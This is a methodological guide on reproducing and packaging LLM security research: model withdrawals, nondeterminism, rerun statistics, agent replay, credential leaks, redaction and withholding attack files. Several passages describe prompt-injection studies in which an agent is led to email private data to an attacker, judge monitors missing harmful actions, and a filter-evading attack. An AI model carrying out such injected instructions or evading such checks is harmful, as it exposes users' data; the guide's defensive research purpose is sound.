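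The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and customers got it back on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Bove (2026) confirmed the return in the *Fortune* article *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Mythos 5, which had never been on general sale, went back to a group of US organisations first.

For 19 days, no customer could rerun an experiment on Fable 5, no matter how good the artifact was. USENIX usually gives artifact evaluators four weeks, so an evaluator could have lost two-thirds of that time.

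Fable 5 had also changed slightly when it returned in July. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI model that screens requests, to stop the technique that had prompted the order. The company reports that the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless coding requests more often. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests.

Suppose researchers had found on 10 June that an attack on Fable 5 worked in 40 of 100 attempts, and a checker who reran it in July found that it worked in 2 of 100. The rerun would show that the attack now rarely works, but not that the June result was wrong. Both records would have the same product name, so the researchers also need to record the date and the state of the safeguards. Anthropic notifies users when it blocks a request, so the researchers can log each block.

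### Different replies at temperature zero

Many authors set the temperature to zero to make results repeatable, but the same prompt often still gives different replies. At this setting the model always chooses the next word, or piece of a word, with the highest probability. The computed probabilities can vary slightly, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

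A server usually processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which word the model picks when two are almost tied, and every later word then depends on that choice.

The effect can be large for agents, which take many steps. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) had models resume their own recorded runs partway through, at temperature zero. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters departed from its earlier actions in 90–96% of the resumed runs, and one with 14 billion parameters did so in 50–53%. Gonuguntla links the difference to the models' number formats (FP8 and AWQ), but the models also differ in size, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

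A fixed random seed doesn't guarantee identical output either. In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, discussed below, a replay with matching seeds still differed from the original. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) reports a similar problem when AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, runs on different kinds of processor.

People who run a model themselves can remove much of this variation. They need to use the same hardware and software versions each time, and the software must add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Software that does this usually runs the model more slowly. Customers of a hosted model normally can't choose its hardware or software.

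### What each kind of check can detect

Since exact repetition is often impossible, authors should plan for three kinds of check.

| Check | What the checker needs | What it can detect | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute from frozen evidence | Stored replies, scripts and an ordinary computer | Wrong totals, missing attempts, scoring errors | Whether the replies are genuine, or would occur again |
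| Rerun on open weights | The exact weight files and suitable hardware | Invented or lucky results, if the study used those weights | Whether the result holds for a closed model |
| Rerun on the hosted model | An account, money and a model that is still available | Whether the effect occurs now | Whether a different result comes from an error or from a changed model |

Recomputing published numbers from the frozen evidence should always be possible, because it doesn't depend on the provider. Reviewers of the guardrail study by Ahad and colleagues can do this without an account or a graphics processor, and those with the necessary access can also rerun the experiments. The researchers keep new runs separate from the frozen evidence, so a later model reply can't replace one used to calculate a published number.

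The stored files should include the verdicts of any judge model, because a checker without them has to run the judge again and may get a different answer. Wang proves a version of this point, but only within a formal model of systems that use a judge to settle conflicts in an agent's memory. In that model, replays can be consistent only if the system logs each verdict and identifies the evidence, prompt, seed, model, temperature and tools behind it.

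Some authors combine recomputing and rerunning in a single script. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) treats saved replies from commercial models as the source of record. Its scripts never replace a saved reply and call the model only if a reply is missing. This saves money and allows the analysis to be repeated after the models are retired.

The same rule could mix replies from different versions of a model if files go missing. Suppose ten of M's 100 saved replies were lost. The script would request ten new ones from today's M and combine them with the 90 old ones, so the total would not be accurate for either version. Authors can prevent this with an offline setting that stops the script when it can't find a reply.

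Open weights allow a much stronger check if the original study used them, because the checker can generate new replies from the same files and the provider can't retire a copy that others have saved. Even so, *DFIP* (2026), which reports GPU timings among its results, treats a rebuilt environment as a new experimental condition. Its verification command checks only the archived evidence, and anyone who repeats the timings has to record the new setup and results separately.

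If a study used a closed model, a checker can run the attack on an open one instead. This can confirm that the code runs and that the attack works on some model, but the success rate is weak evidence about the closed model. Evertz and colleagues found that 34 of the 72 papers they reviewed generalized results from particular models to others without enough testing. Authors can avoid this by running the main experiment on both an open and a closed model and reporting the results as separate claims, so that at least the claim about the open model stays repeatable.

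On a hosted model, a rerun is most useful for claims about patterns. Yang collected three judges' verdicts again, using the versions recorded for an earlier collection but different instructions and a different way of sending the cases. One judge now missed 72 of 560 harmful actions instead of 48. Another raised false alarms on 76 of 379 harmless actions instead of 6. The study's central finding still held: two judge models tend to miss the same cases, while a rule-based filter misses different ones. Authors should state whether they claim a rate or a pattern, because a rerun may contradict one and support the other.

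### A record for every call

To explain a different result, the checker needs to know what happened on each call. Yang's records for the DeepSeek judge contain the served model, the time, a hash of the prompt and the raw reply. *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes* (2026) made 133,390 calls through software that doesn't accept a seed. Its records also include the provider's request identifiers and the number of tokens, the pieces of text that models process and providers bill for. For one of M's 100 attempts, a record might look like this, with invented values and shortened hashes:

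```json
{
  "attempt": 17,
  "time": "2026-10-02T09:31:44Z",
  "model_requested": "M-2026-09-14",
  "model_served": "M-2026-09-14",
  "request_id": "req_7f3a...",
  "prompt_sha256": "b21c...77e0",
  "temperature": 0.7,
  "input_tokens": 2140,
  "output_tokens": 318,
  "blocked_by_safeguard": false,
  "retry_of": null,
  "reply_file": "replies/017.json"
}
```

The field for retries matters because authors could otherwise hide failures by repeating requests. They can fill in the safeguard field accurately only if the provider announces its interventions. Authors should leave a field empty when they don't know the value. If they copy the requested model name into the field for the served model, readers won't be able to see whether the two differed.

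### Does frozen evidence prove more than arithmetic?

A sceptic can object that recomputing 40 successes confirms the authors' arithmetic but not their experiment, because they could have invented the replies or kept only those that supported their claim.

Although the objection about authenticity is valid, readers can still check a lot with saved replies. Many errors in this field are in the scoring, as with the keyword matching that Nguyen and colleagues tested, and readers can find them without collecting new replies. If the package contains the complete raw replies and not just a table of verdicts, readers can apply another judge, read the transcripts or exclude doubtful requests.

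A rerun also can't replace the old files. In the invented Fable 5 example, the system had changed by July, so only the June transcripts could show whether the 40 successes were real. If a model has been retired, the old files may be the only evidence left.

While M is still available, a checker can test for fabrication by resending 20 of the 100 requests, chosen at random. If M's true success rate is 40%, the chance of two or fewer successes is about 0.4%. If the authors made up their result and the true rate is 2%, the chance of three or more successes is about 0.7%. Twenty requests are therefore enough to distinguish a real effect from a large fabrication, as long as the model hasn't changed. The frozen evidence can then support the exact rate.

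### Why recorded agent runs can mislead

Old logs are not a reliable way to estimate how a new version of M would behave in the mailbox without running it, because an agent's actions determine what it sees next. If the new version opens a different email at step 3, the recorded steps from 4 onwards describe a situation that it would never have reached. Such estimates do work for single questions, because a question stays the same whichever version answers it.

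Gonuguntla measured how quickly the logs become invalid, using agents that repair real software bugs. Each agent worked on a task from start to finish. Gonuguntla then went back to a point 30% or 70% of the way through, rebuilt the environment by repeating the recorded actions, and let either the other model or, as a control, the same model continue from there. The environment was restored exactly in 707 of 708 branches.

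After an early switch, the new model's first action differed from the log in 74–77% of branches, compared with 6% of the larger model's control branches and 35% of the smaller model's. Only 3–8% of the later recorded steps still matched the new model's situation, compared with 34–39% after a late switch.

Gonuguntla also used the logs to predict whether each switched run would solve its task. The predictions were right in 97–100% of cases, but only because almost every run failed. In five cases, either the run succeeded or it was predicted to, and all five predictions were wrong. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of the five. This is a small sample, and the study used two small models from one family, which solved at most 3% of the tasks unaided. The evidence that the steps diverge is much stronger than the evidence on outcomes.

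The same problem affects tests of defences. A log can show which actions a defence would have blocked, but not what the agent would have done afterwards. In live tests by Ahad and colleagues, a defence blocked 13 unauthorised actions suggested in outside text, and in 12 of these cases the agent went on to do what the user wanted. The defence also blocked nine authorised actions, and none of those nine runs produced the result the user had authorised.

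Replaying the recorded ending can hide a change in the model's action. Ahad and colleagues stopped recorded runs just before a sensitive action, had a model generate that action again, and then replayed the original later steps. In 23 of the 78 combinations of model and decision they tested, the task still counted as a success although the action or its effect had changed. The model had called the right tool in 22 of those 23. A checker who compared only tool names or final outcomes would have missed these changes. In the mailbox example, M could use the correct "send" tool but address the message to the wrong person.

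To test a new model or a defence, researchers need to restore the environment and run the agent live. They should also rerun the old model from the same point, because some of the difference in results is normal variation between runs.

In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026), a connection error cut off one of 192 simulated episodes. The researchers published a dated amendment that allowed them to repeat it, but not episodes with invalid or unwelcome answers. The new replies differed from those before the break, so they used the whole new episode instead of attaching its ending to the old beginning. They also kept the failed attempt on file.

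### When is 33 out of 100 a different result?

Suppose the authors recorded 40 successes in 100 attempts on M, and a checker gets 33 in 100 on a rerun. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it typically varies by chance, is

√(0.40 × 0.60/100 + 0.33 × 0.67/100) ≈ 0.068,

or 6.8 percentage points, if the attempts are independent. The gap of 7 points is about one standard error. Two runs of an unchanged model would differ by at least this much about 30% of the time, so the rerun is weak evidence that anything has changed. The result also falls within the 27 to 53 successes that the index row allows.

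The rerun is equally weak evidence that nothing has changed. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 20 points to a rise of about 6. A checker should give this interval and report that the rerun was compatible with the claim, not that M behaves as before.

A larger sample could settle the matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each run needs about

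*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

attempts. For 40% and 33%, that is about 740 in each run. For a 90% chance it is about 990.

The checker can't reach this precision alone, because nobody can add attempts to the original 100 if M has changed since that run. The standard error from those 100 attempts is 4.9 points, so even with an unlimited rerun, only a gap of at least about 9.6 points would be significant. Authors who want others to be able to detect a 7-point change have to collect a larger sample while the model is available.

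A checker can also use the formula to estimate when a substituted model is detectable from its behaviour alone. At the rates Evertz and colleagues measured, about 110 attempts on each of the two GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshots would usually be enough to tell them apart, but the two GPT-4 snapshots would need about 5,500 each. A provider could therefore replace a model with a similar version without any ordinary rerun revealing it.

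Storing the result of each request can make the same 100 attempts more informative. Suppose both runs used the same 100 requests, once each, and the number of successes fell from 40 to 33. With no real change, shifts in either direction would be equally likely. If eight requests went from success to failure and one went the other way, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. If 12 went from success to failure and five went the other way, it would occur about 14% of the time. A checker needs the stored results to tell these cases apart, because the totals are the same in both.

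All these figures assume that the attempts are independent. Ten tries at each of ten requests provide less information than 100 different requests, because some requests are easier to attack than others. *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes* handles this by calculating its intervals across applications instead of individual calls. Researchers who try each request on M several times should likewise count requests instead of tries, so a sample of 740 would need 740 different requests.

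## How are credentials, private data and authors' identities kept out of the archive?

The detailed records that help a checker explain a changed result can also expose people. A log of M's 100 attempts might contain the authors' access key, a stranger's email and the name of a university server. Authors can cancel the key, but they can't take back the email once someone has downloaded it. The server's name could reveal who the authors are, which matters mostly during double-blind review because their names are on the public copy.

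### Where credentials hide

A credential is a password, key or token that gives access to an account. Authors rarely publish one on purpose. It usually slips out in a file they forgot to check:

- Configuration files often contain the key so that the program can read it when it starts.
- Notebooks, which combine code with its results, save what each step printed. If the authors once printed their settings, the key stays in the saved output even after they delete the line of code.
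- Request logs may contain the key many times over, because the program sends it with every request to a hosted model.
- Container images, which package a program with its environment, consist of layers, one for each build step. If one step copies in a key and the next deletes it, the earlier layer still contains the key.
- Version histories work in a similar way. Deleting a file today leaves it in every older commit.

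*Your Space is My Zone* (2026) examined applications on hubs where people share AI models, and found 3,418 different leaked tokens in 4,846 applications. Source code was the main route, with 2,934 tokens on Hugging Face alone. Container images exposed 357 tokens on Hugging Face and 393 on another hub, Replicate. Hugging Face's existing secret scanner had missed many of these. The study covers public applications in general, so it is better evidence of where keys leak than of how often researchers leak them.

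Researchers also leak keys through the source files of their papers. *Hidden Secrets in the arXiv* (Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.7 million papers on the preprint site arXiv, which publishes the files that authors upload to build their PDFs. It found access keys, private encryption keys, passwords and complete version histories. In 88% of the papers, the source contained something the PDF didn't need, but this figure includes ordinary comments and leftover text.

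Papers related to leading security conferences had significantly more of this hidden material, so security experts are evidently no more careful than others. Artifacts may contain it too if authors include a manuscript's source so that reviewers can check its numbers. Existing cleaning tools were unreliable. The researchers' own tool dealt with 90% of the problems, leaving authors to find the rest.

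### Why deleting a leaked key isn't enough

Authors who find a key in a published file should first have the provider revoke it, because deleting the file doesn't affect copies that other people have already made. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites Meli and colleagues' finding that many keys committed to public GitHub repositories still worked long afterward.

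Deletion is even less useful because conferences require permanent archives. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (Pennekamp, Lohmöller et al., 2026) compares how far authors can repair different leaks on arXiv, which normally keeps every version. Authors can revoke a key or restrict access to a linked document, but they can't withdraw a private remark in the text. Of the other sites considered, Zenodo is the most similar to arXiv, and USENIX and IEEE S&P recommend putting the final artifact there. Uploading a corrected version to Zenodo would leave the earlier one in place.

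Authors should revoke a key even if they don't know whether anyone has used it, and can then check the account for requests they didn't make. Anyone else who finds a key shouldn't test it by logging in. Pennekamp and colleagues reviewed three studies of arXiv source files and found no sign that any of the researchers had tried the credentials, so nobody knows how many still worked.

### What scanners found in security artifacts

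Rani and Rossow scanned 1,388 artifacts that contained code, from papers published between 2023 and 2025 at ACM CCS, NDSS, IEEE S&P and USENIX Security. They used Semgrep to search the code for risky patterns, and Trivy to search for third-party software with known flaws and, in a separate mode, for passwords, tokens and private keys. After removing exact duplicates, they had 132,431 candidate findings.

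The total is the sum of 75,851 findings about code and 56,580 about outside software, so it includes no leaked credentials. The paper gives no separate count of them either, so readers can't tell whether the search for credentials found nothing or the researchers left out its results. The study therefore can't support a claim about how often security artifacts contain keys.

To see how many findings mattered, the researchers reviewed five examples of each of the 50 most widespread types. They judged 112 of the 250 examples (44.80%) relevant to security. In 102 of these, safer code would be advisable, but they found no way for an outsider to exploit the weakness in the artifact's current use. The other ten, or 4% of the sample, had a plausible route to harm if someone reused the artifact. These percentages don't apply to all 132,431 findings, because the sample left out the rarer types and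 gave each common type equal weight.

An archive can put a credential at risk without containing it. In one of the ten artifacts, the automated build wrote code-signing keys to temporary files and then ran an outside component, identified by a version label that its publisher could redirect to different code. Anyone who took over the component could have accessed the keys.

Rani and Rossow also built SAFE, a language model agent that reads the surrounding code and judges whether a warning matters. With Claude Sonnet 5, it agreed with their own yes-or-no judgements in 94.4% of cases, but when it had to sort findings by type, it recognised only four of the ten plausible risks. With GPT-5.6, it recognised nine but raised six false alarms. Ten cases are too few to show which model authors should trust. SAFE cost about $0.23 per finding with Claude Sonnet 5, or roughly $22 for an artifact with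 the average number of findings, which most authors can afford.

### Private data in prompts and transcripts

An agent's transcript includes whatever the agent read. If the researchers connected M to a real mailbox, the 100 transcripts may contain messages from people who never agreed to take part in a study. Private data can also be in prompts, in tool results, and in logs the authors didn't plan to keep. *Your Space is My Zone* counted 1,068 applications that logged the addresses of images, videos or datasets that users submitted.

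The simplest protection is to fill the mailbox with messages from invented people before the experiment. The messages can contain realistic bank details and passwords, and the authors can publish every transcript in full. This doesn't work for studies of how real users talk to a model, so those authors have to remove private data afterwards.

Some credentials and private data may be in fields that artifact authors can't read. Several providers return a model's reasoning in encrypted form, and agent software often saves it with the visible conversation. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) found credentials or personal data in these fields in 4.9% of 6,708 public agent sessions, including some that no longer appeared in the visible text. The researchers' technique for reading the fields stopped working after they reported it to the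 providers, so artifact authors can't inspect the fields and should delete them. Scoring scripts don't need them, but deleting them may prevent others from resuming a recorded run with its original reasoning.

Removing names doesn't make a conversation anonymous. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent internet access and text by people who had not used their real names. As *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* describes, the agent identified users of the discussion site Hacker News and participants in Anthropic Interviewer, a set of interviews about AI. The researchers report high precision, so the agent was usually right when it named someone, though it couldn't necessarily identify everyone. They estimate that a human investigator would need hours to do the same.

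A transcript might mention a person's profession, home town and unusual research project, which together could identify the person even if no single detail would. Authors need to read transcripts for such combinations, because a search for names and phone numbers won't find them. Hashing the details doesn't help, since outsiders can guess short values, hash them and compare the results. If a transcript makes no sense without the identifying details, the authors may have to withhold it.

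### Traces of the authors

USENIX holds authors solely responsible for removing anything from the artifact that identifies them, and names usernames, organisation names and commit history as examples. The package for the claim about M could contain all of the traces below, which are invented examples.

| Trace | Example | What the authors can do |
|---|---|---|
| Username in a file path | An error message with `/home/jdoe/m-attack/run.py` | Use paths relative to the package's own folder |
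| Server name | `gpu3.cs.example.edu` in a training log | Replace it with a description of the hardware |
| Commit history | A name and email address on every saved change | Export the files without the history |
| Account identifier | The research group's customer number in M's replies | Replace it and keep the original privately |
| Document properties | The author field of a spreadsheet or PDF | Clear the properties and check the new file |
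| Link | A shared document that displays its owner's name | Put a copy of the document in the archive |

Authors can usually keep the provider's request identifiers in the archive, because they are useful as evidence and most reviewers can't trace them to a person. A customer number that also appears elsewhere online is riskier.

Links need checking because they can identify an author even when the archive doesn't display a name. Software Heritage, a source code archive, gives each file an identifier that can include the address of the original repository, and therefore the owner's username. *anonymous code with swh*, a short guide to citing such files, shows how to shorten the identifier to the part that describes the file's contents. The shorter link opens the same file, so any name written in the file is still visible.

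### What anonymising services do and don't hide

USENIX recommends anonymous.4open.science, which runs the open-source program Anonymous Github. It shows reviewers a copy of a GitHub repository and hides the names of the repository, its owner and their organisation. It can also replace chosen terms in file names, folder names and the files themselves. For the current USENIX round, authors enter the conference code "SEC27", which sets the link to expire at the right time.

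The program replaces only the terms that authors put on its list. If they list "Jane Doe" but forget the username "jdoe42", reviewers will see the username. It also can't remove a name from a screenshot or detect that a building plan shows a particular laboratory. It doesn't select passwords or private messages for removal, so authors have to clean the repository before they connect it.

Automatic replacement can also damage the code. If an author is called Max, a tool that ignores capitalisation might also replace Python's `max` function and break the script. Authors should therefore download and run the anonymised copy that reviewers will use, because the original may work even when that copy doesn't.

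A reviewer may also find the same code elsewhere. A contributor to SoundSoftware (2011), a code-hosting site for researchers, pointed out that a persistent person could search public repositories for matching files. No anonymising service can prevent this while the original is public. Authors can make their repository private until the decision, but anyone who copied it earlier still has the files.

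Preprints offer an easier way to identify authors. USENIX lets authors post a preprint under their own names during review, and promises only that its reviewers won't go out of their way to identify them. The preprint of *Ghost in the Context* includes both Santos-Grueiro's name and the archive's anonymous address, so searching for the address could lead to the name. Authors can avoid this by leaving the address out of the preprint until the review is over.

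### Can a reviewer still guess who wrote it?

A fully cleaned package still contains clues to its authors' identities in its subject and style. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave language models a paper's title and abstract and a list of five possible authors, one of whom had written it. Qwen2.5-72B ranked the right person first in 42% of cases, compared with 11% for twenty graduate researchers who did the same task.

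The comparison exaggerates the model's advantage. Random guessing among five candidates would be right 20% of the time, so the human researchers did worse than chance, for reasons that aren't clear. The model was about twice as accurate as guessing, and its fourfold lead over these researchers doesn't show how it would compare with an informed reviewer.

The choice of candidates also matters a lot. For each paper, Gloire and Mitra used the model's confidence scores to shortlist possible authors. The probability that a random shortlist of the same average length would include the real author is that length divided by five.

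| How the researchers chose the other four candidates | Average shortlist | Shortlist includes the author | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, from unrelated fields | 1.82 names | 84% | 36% |
| Experts suggested by Semantic Scholar | 1.95 names | 62% | 39% |
| Experts found through OpenAlex | 2.78 names | 51% | 56% |

The model did no better than chance on the OpenAlex candidates, whose research was the most closely related. It seems to have recognised the authors' topics more than anything personal in their abstracts. In a small field, a reviewer can often recognise those topics without a model. Real reviewers also see the full text, the references and the artifact, which may contain further clues.

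Writing style can reveal who wrote an artifact. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, built an agent that identifies who wrote a news article from measurable features of its style. They also found that guided rewriting made authors harder to identify while keeping the meaning. Researchers could rewrite an artifact's instructions this way, but they shouldn't rewrite prompts or transcripts, because those are the evidence.

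Machine learning can also identify a programmer by coding style, even among hundreds of candidates. No algorithm can disguise every possible program so that its style matches several programmers equally well. It is reasonable to expect authors to remove names and accounts, but not to make their identities impossible to guess.

### A cleaning procedure

Doing the checks in the order below avoids repeating work. Authors should first make a private copy of the unedited files so they can still answer questions about the original evidence.

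1. Create an empty folder and copy in only the files on a written list. The claim-to-artifact index supplies most of the list. Deleting unwanted files from the working folder is riskier, because the authors have to remember every one of them.
2. Export the files without their version history. If the package includes a container image, build a new one from the clean files, since deleting a file from the old image leaves it in an earlier layer.
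3. Replace each credential with a named placeholder, such as `KEY_FOR_MODEL_M`, and explain where users should enter their own. If the original key has ever been in a shared file, revoke it.
4. Scan everything, including notebooks and compressed files. Use one tool to look for credentials, and then search for the authors' names, usernames, email addresses, employers and servers.
5. Redact the logs and transcripts, remove any encrypted reasoning, and repeat the scan.
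6. Test a copy on a clean machine that has none of the authors' credentials. Follow the written instructions and recompute every claim from the frozen evidence.
7. Hash the cleaned files and write the manifest.

Santos-Grueiro's archive is a good example of the first three steps. It leaves out version history, author and institution details, credentials, caches, partial runs, unnecessary logs, and any raw model text that isn't needed to check the claims. Reviewers can check the results without credentials. Authors who leave out partial runs should still state how many there were and why they stopped.

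A person needs to read the results of the scan in step 4. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a collection of 97,479 possible secrets that pattern matching had found in 818 GitHub repositories. People checked each one and confirmed 15,084, or about 15%. The rest included dummy passwords and placeholders. After dismissing five false alarms, a person may easily dismiss a real key too. A scan with no warnings also doesn't prove that the archive is free of secrets, since scanners can miss them, as Hugging Face's scanner did with some tokens.

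Step 6 can reveal that a script depends on the authors' own account. For example, it might work on their laptop only because it reads a key from a settings folder outside the package. The clean machine should have a neutral username, such as "reviewer", because running the code may write new file paths into notebooks and logs. For the same reason, authors should throw away the tested copy and submit one that has not been run.

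Authors compute the hashes last because every earlier step changes the files. If the test leads to a correction, they need to scan the corrected files before hashing. After acceptance they can restore their names in the public copy, but the credentials and private data stay out.

### When redaction breaks a check

Removing text can change a result, because the scoring script may need the removed text. Suppose an attempt on M counts as a success if M sends a private message to the attacker's address. Of the 100 attempts in the original logs, M sent a message to the attacker in 40, sent one to the colleague named by the user in 25, and sent nothing in 35.

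The authors then replace every email address with `[REDACTED]`. If the script still searches for the attacker's original address, it counts no successes. If they change it to search for `[REDACTED]`, it counts 65, because it can no longer distinguish the attacker's address from the others. The paper's figure was right, but nobody can recompute it from the redacted files.

To solve this problem, the authors replace the attacker's address with a typed placeholder, `[EMAIL_ATTACKER]`, and the colleague's with `[EMAIL_COLLEAGUE]`. They make the same replacements in the scoring rule, so the script can tell the addresses apart again and counts 40.

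However, if a placeholder always stands for the same person, readers can collect everything the transcripts mention about that person. With enough details, someone could identify them, as Lermen and colleagues did with pseudonymous profiles. Authors can reduce this risk by using new placeholders in each transcript, unless the analysis requires following one person across several. The claim about M doesn't require this, because the script scores each attempt separately.

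Placeholders don't help if the score depends on the wording they replace. For example, scoring may involve checking whether M repeated a confidential sentence exactly, or using a judge model to rate how much private information a reply gives away. The authors should score the original text and store the verdicts before redacting it. Checkers can count those verdicts but can't verify them without the original text, so the index should mark the claim as based on stored scores.

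A log of redactions helps checkers see where this applies. For one of M's transcripts, an entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "file": "replies/017.json",
  "field": "tool_calls[2].recipient",
  "removed": "email address",
  "placeholder": "[EMAIL_ATTACKER]",
  "reason": "may belong to a real person",
  "used_in_scoring": true
}
```

The log must not contain the removed value or an ordinary hash of it. Authors should also look for hashes recorded before redaction. A hash of an original prompt, for example, won't match the redacted prompt, and someone could use it to confirm a guess at the removed text. Authors can replace such a hash with a commitment that includes a secret random value, or leave it out and note this in the log.

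Finally, before the paper deadline, the authors should run the whole analysis on both the original and the redacted files and compare the verdict for each attempt. Comparing only the totals can hide mistakes. If redaction turns attempt 17 from a success into a failure and attempt 52 from a failure into a success, the total is still 40 successes in both copies. If the authors can't fix a difference without exposing someone, the index should give both results, for example 40 from the original files and 38 from the public copy, and list the attempts that changed.

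## What should authors do when a component cannot be made public?

Some files are unsafe to publish even after redaction. An attack input, for example, may still work after the authors remove every name from it. Authors can publish the rest of the artifact and arrange for someone else to check the withheld component. How they should do this depends on why they can't release it.

### The reason decides the remedy

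Calling a component "sensitive" tells readers too little, because the usual reasons for withholding call for different remedies.

| Reason | What the authors can do | When the reason ends |
|---|---|---|
| A licence forbids redistribution | Name the exact version, publish its hash and explain how readers can get their own copy | When the owner changes the licence |
| A confidentiality agreement | Ask the other party to let reviewers or an auditor see the material, and publish the code that processes it | On the date in the agreement, or when the other party consents |
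| Privacy of study subjects | Publish totals and invented records in the same format, and share the originals only on terms the subjects accepted | Often never |
| An unfixed vulnerability | Report it to the developer, publish a commitment and set a condition for release | When users have had time to install a fix |
| Material that would help attackers in general | Give it to reviewers and vetted researchers, and publish a reduced version | When defences catch up, which may take years |

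Reviewers can use these differences to recognise a poor excuse for withholding a component. A licence may stop authors from sharing a dataset, but it doesn't make the data secret, so it can't justify hiding the dataset's name or version. An unfixed vulnerability can justify delaying the release of a component but not withholding it permanently.

Authors can have two reasons to withhold the same file. If they tested M on a real mailbox, the transcripts contain both a working attack and strangers' email. The first reason no longer applies once M's developer fixes the flaw, but the second still does. The authors should list both, because otherwise a colleague who sees the fix announced may release the email too.

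Confidentiality agreements are the hardest to deal with afterwards, because the authors may have promised not to show the material to anyone. USENIX accepts such an agreement as a reason to withhold an artifact even from reviewers. Authors have the most bargaining power before they sign, so that is the best time to ask for a clause that lets reviewers inspect the material.

### What goes into an omission record

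An omission record lists what is missing and what readers can do about it. The following is a complete, invented record for the claim about M (C1 in the index).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | The attack inputs for all 100 attempts, and the full text of the 40 successful replies |
| Reason | Unfixed vulnerability. The authors reported it to M's developer on 5 October 2026. The developer has confirmed it but has not released a fix. |
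| Claims that depend on it | C1. Readers of the public files can count the 40 stored verdicts but can't score those 40 replies again. |
| Who can get access, and how | Paper reviewers and artifact evaluators receive the complete files in confidence. After publication, other researchers can apply through a restricted Zenodo record. The university's research data office decides within 14 days, on published criteria. |
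| Substitute evidence | All 100 verdicts; the scoring script; the 60 failed replies, with placeholders for the attack text; a separate commitment to each successful reply; the developer's confirmation that the flaw exists |
| Release | 30 days after the developer releases a fix, or on 11 August 2027 if there is none by then. The authors will publish any change to this date with the reason. |

The 30 days follow Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), which describes a 30-day gap between a timely fix and the release of full technical details as current best practice. The later date is the first day of the USENIX symposium, when the conference publishes any papers held back at their authors' request. Without such a date, a developer who never fixed the flaw could keep the evidence secret forever.

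Each piece of substitute evidence supports only part of the claim. The verdicts let readers check the arithmetic, and the commitments show later that nobody swapped a reply. The developer's confirmation shows that the flaw is real but does not support the 40% figure. None of the public evidence shows that the authors scored the 40 successes correctly.

Someone with access can settle that by reading the replies, and even a sample helps. If ten of the 40 "successes" were really failures, a random sample of ten would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. If only four were failures, the figure would be 70%. The reader should choose the sample, because the authors could pick ten real successes.

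### Two real packages

Brito and Baquero, who studied teams of language model agents, withhold components for two of these reasons and treat them differently. One of their attacks evades a filter and cuts correct answers from 21 to 5 out of 65. They promise reviewers the attack script, the defence scripts, the exact scope of the tests and a warning that the attack assumes unusually deep access to the system. They may release the attack script to the public in stages or with defensive material. They can release the aggregate results and less sensitive code more widely.

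Licences may prevent authors from sharing some benchmark files, models and other people's code. They can instead provide hashes, a record of where the files came from, instructions for getting the files, and enough aggregate output for reviewers to evaluate the paper's claims.

Yang studied whether safety checks on agents' actions fail on the same cases. The published artifact includes every check's verdict on all 1,119 test actions, along with scripts that produce byte-identical output on every run. It leaves out the text of the actions, the prompts that contain them, the judge models' raw replies and the collection scripts, because the dangerous actions are commands and code written as attacks. Researchers can ask Yang for these files.

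Yang also lists three results that nobody can recompute from the public artifact. They concern an extra set of rules for cloud services, a second rule engine, and an audit of the condition in which judges didn't see the written descriptions of the cases. This list is the most useful part of the record because readers can see from it that the study's main statistics don't depend on the missing files.

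The reason for withholding is weaker for some files than for others. Withholding two of the three sets of test actions protects very little, because their 930 cases were already public in an earlier software release and Yang says that no case is a new exploit. But the 189 cases in the third set are unpublished, and they matter for checking the cloud rules. By one of the paper's two ways of counting, these rules caught 19 dangerous actions that the older rules had missed, and 17 of them are in the unpublished set.

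Brito and Baquero's package gives reviewers more reliable access than Yang's because reviewers don't have to ask an author, who would then learn of their interest. Ordinary readers can see more precisely from Yang's package what they can't check. Neither package includes a date or condition for releasing the withheld files.

### Who gets to look, and whom must others trust?

Authors can give access to a withheld component in several ways. In each case, people without access have to trust someone.

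| Route | Who sees the component | Whom everyone else has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential submission | The assigned reviewers | The reviewers, to examine it closely and keep it secret |
| Restricted Zenodo record | Anyone the record's owner approves | The owner, to approve critics as readily as friends |
| Remote access to the authors' machine | Evaluators, while they are connected | The authors, who control what the machine runs |
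| Gated model repository | Approved users, who download the weights | The owner, and every user who has a copy |
| Trusted third party | The third party | The third party, to be competent and independent |
| Secure hardware | No one but the component's owner | The chip maker, the cloud company and whoever inspected the software |
| Cryptographic proof | No one but the component's owner | The people who wrote and checked the proof software |

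Confidential submission to reviewers is the simplest option and should be the default. USENIX asks authors to submit artifacts for review even if the artifacts will never be public. But only a few reviewers examine the artifact once, and later readers can't learn what they checked.

A restricted Zenodo record has a public description, but people have to request the files. In its 2026 rules, USENIX recommends this kind of record for sensitive artifacts and suggests a second, open deposit for everything else. Authors who restrict files that aren't sensitive lose their paper's acceptance. Authors may eventually lose interest in the files, so the record should name an office or a second person who can approve requests.

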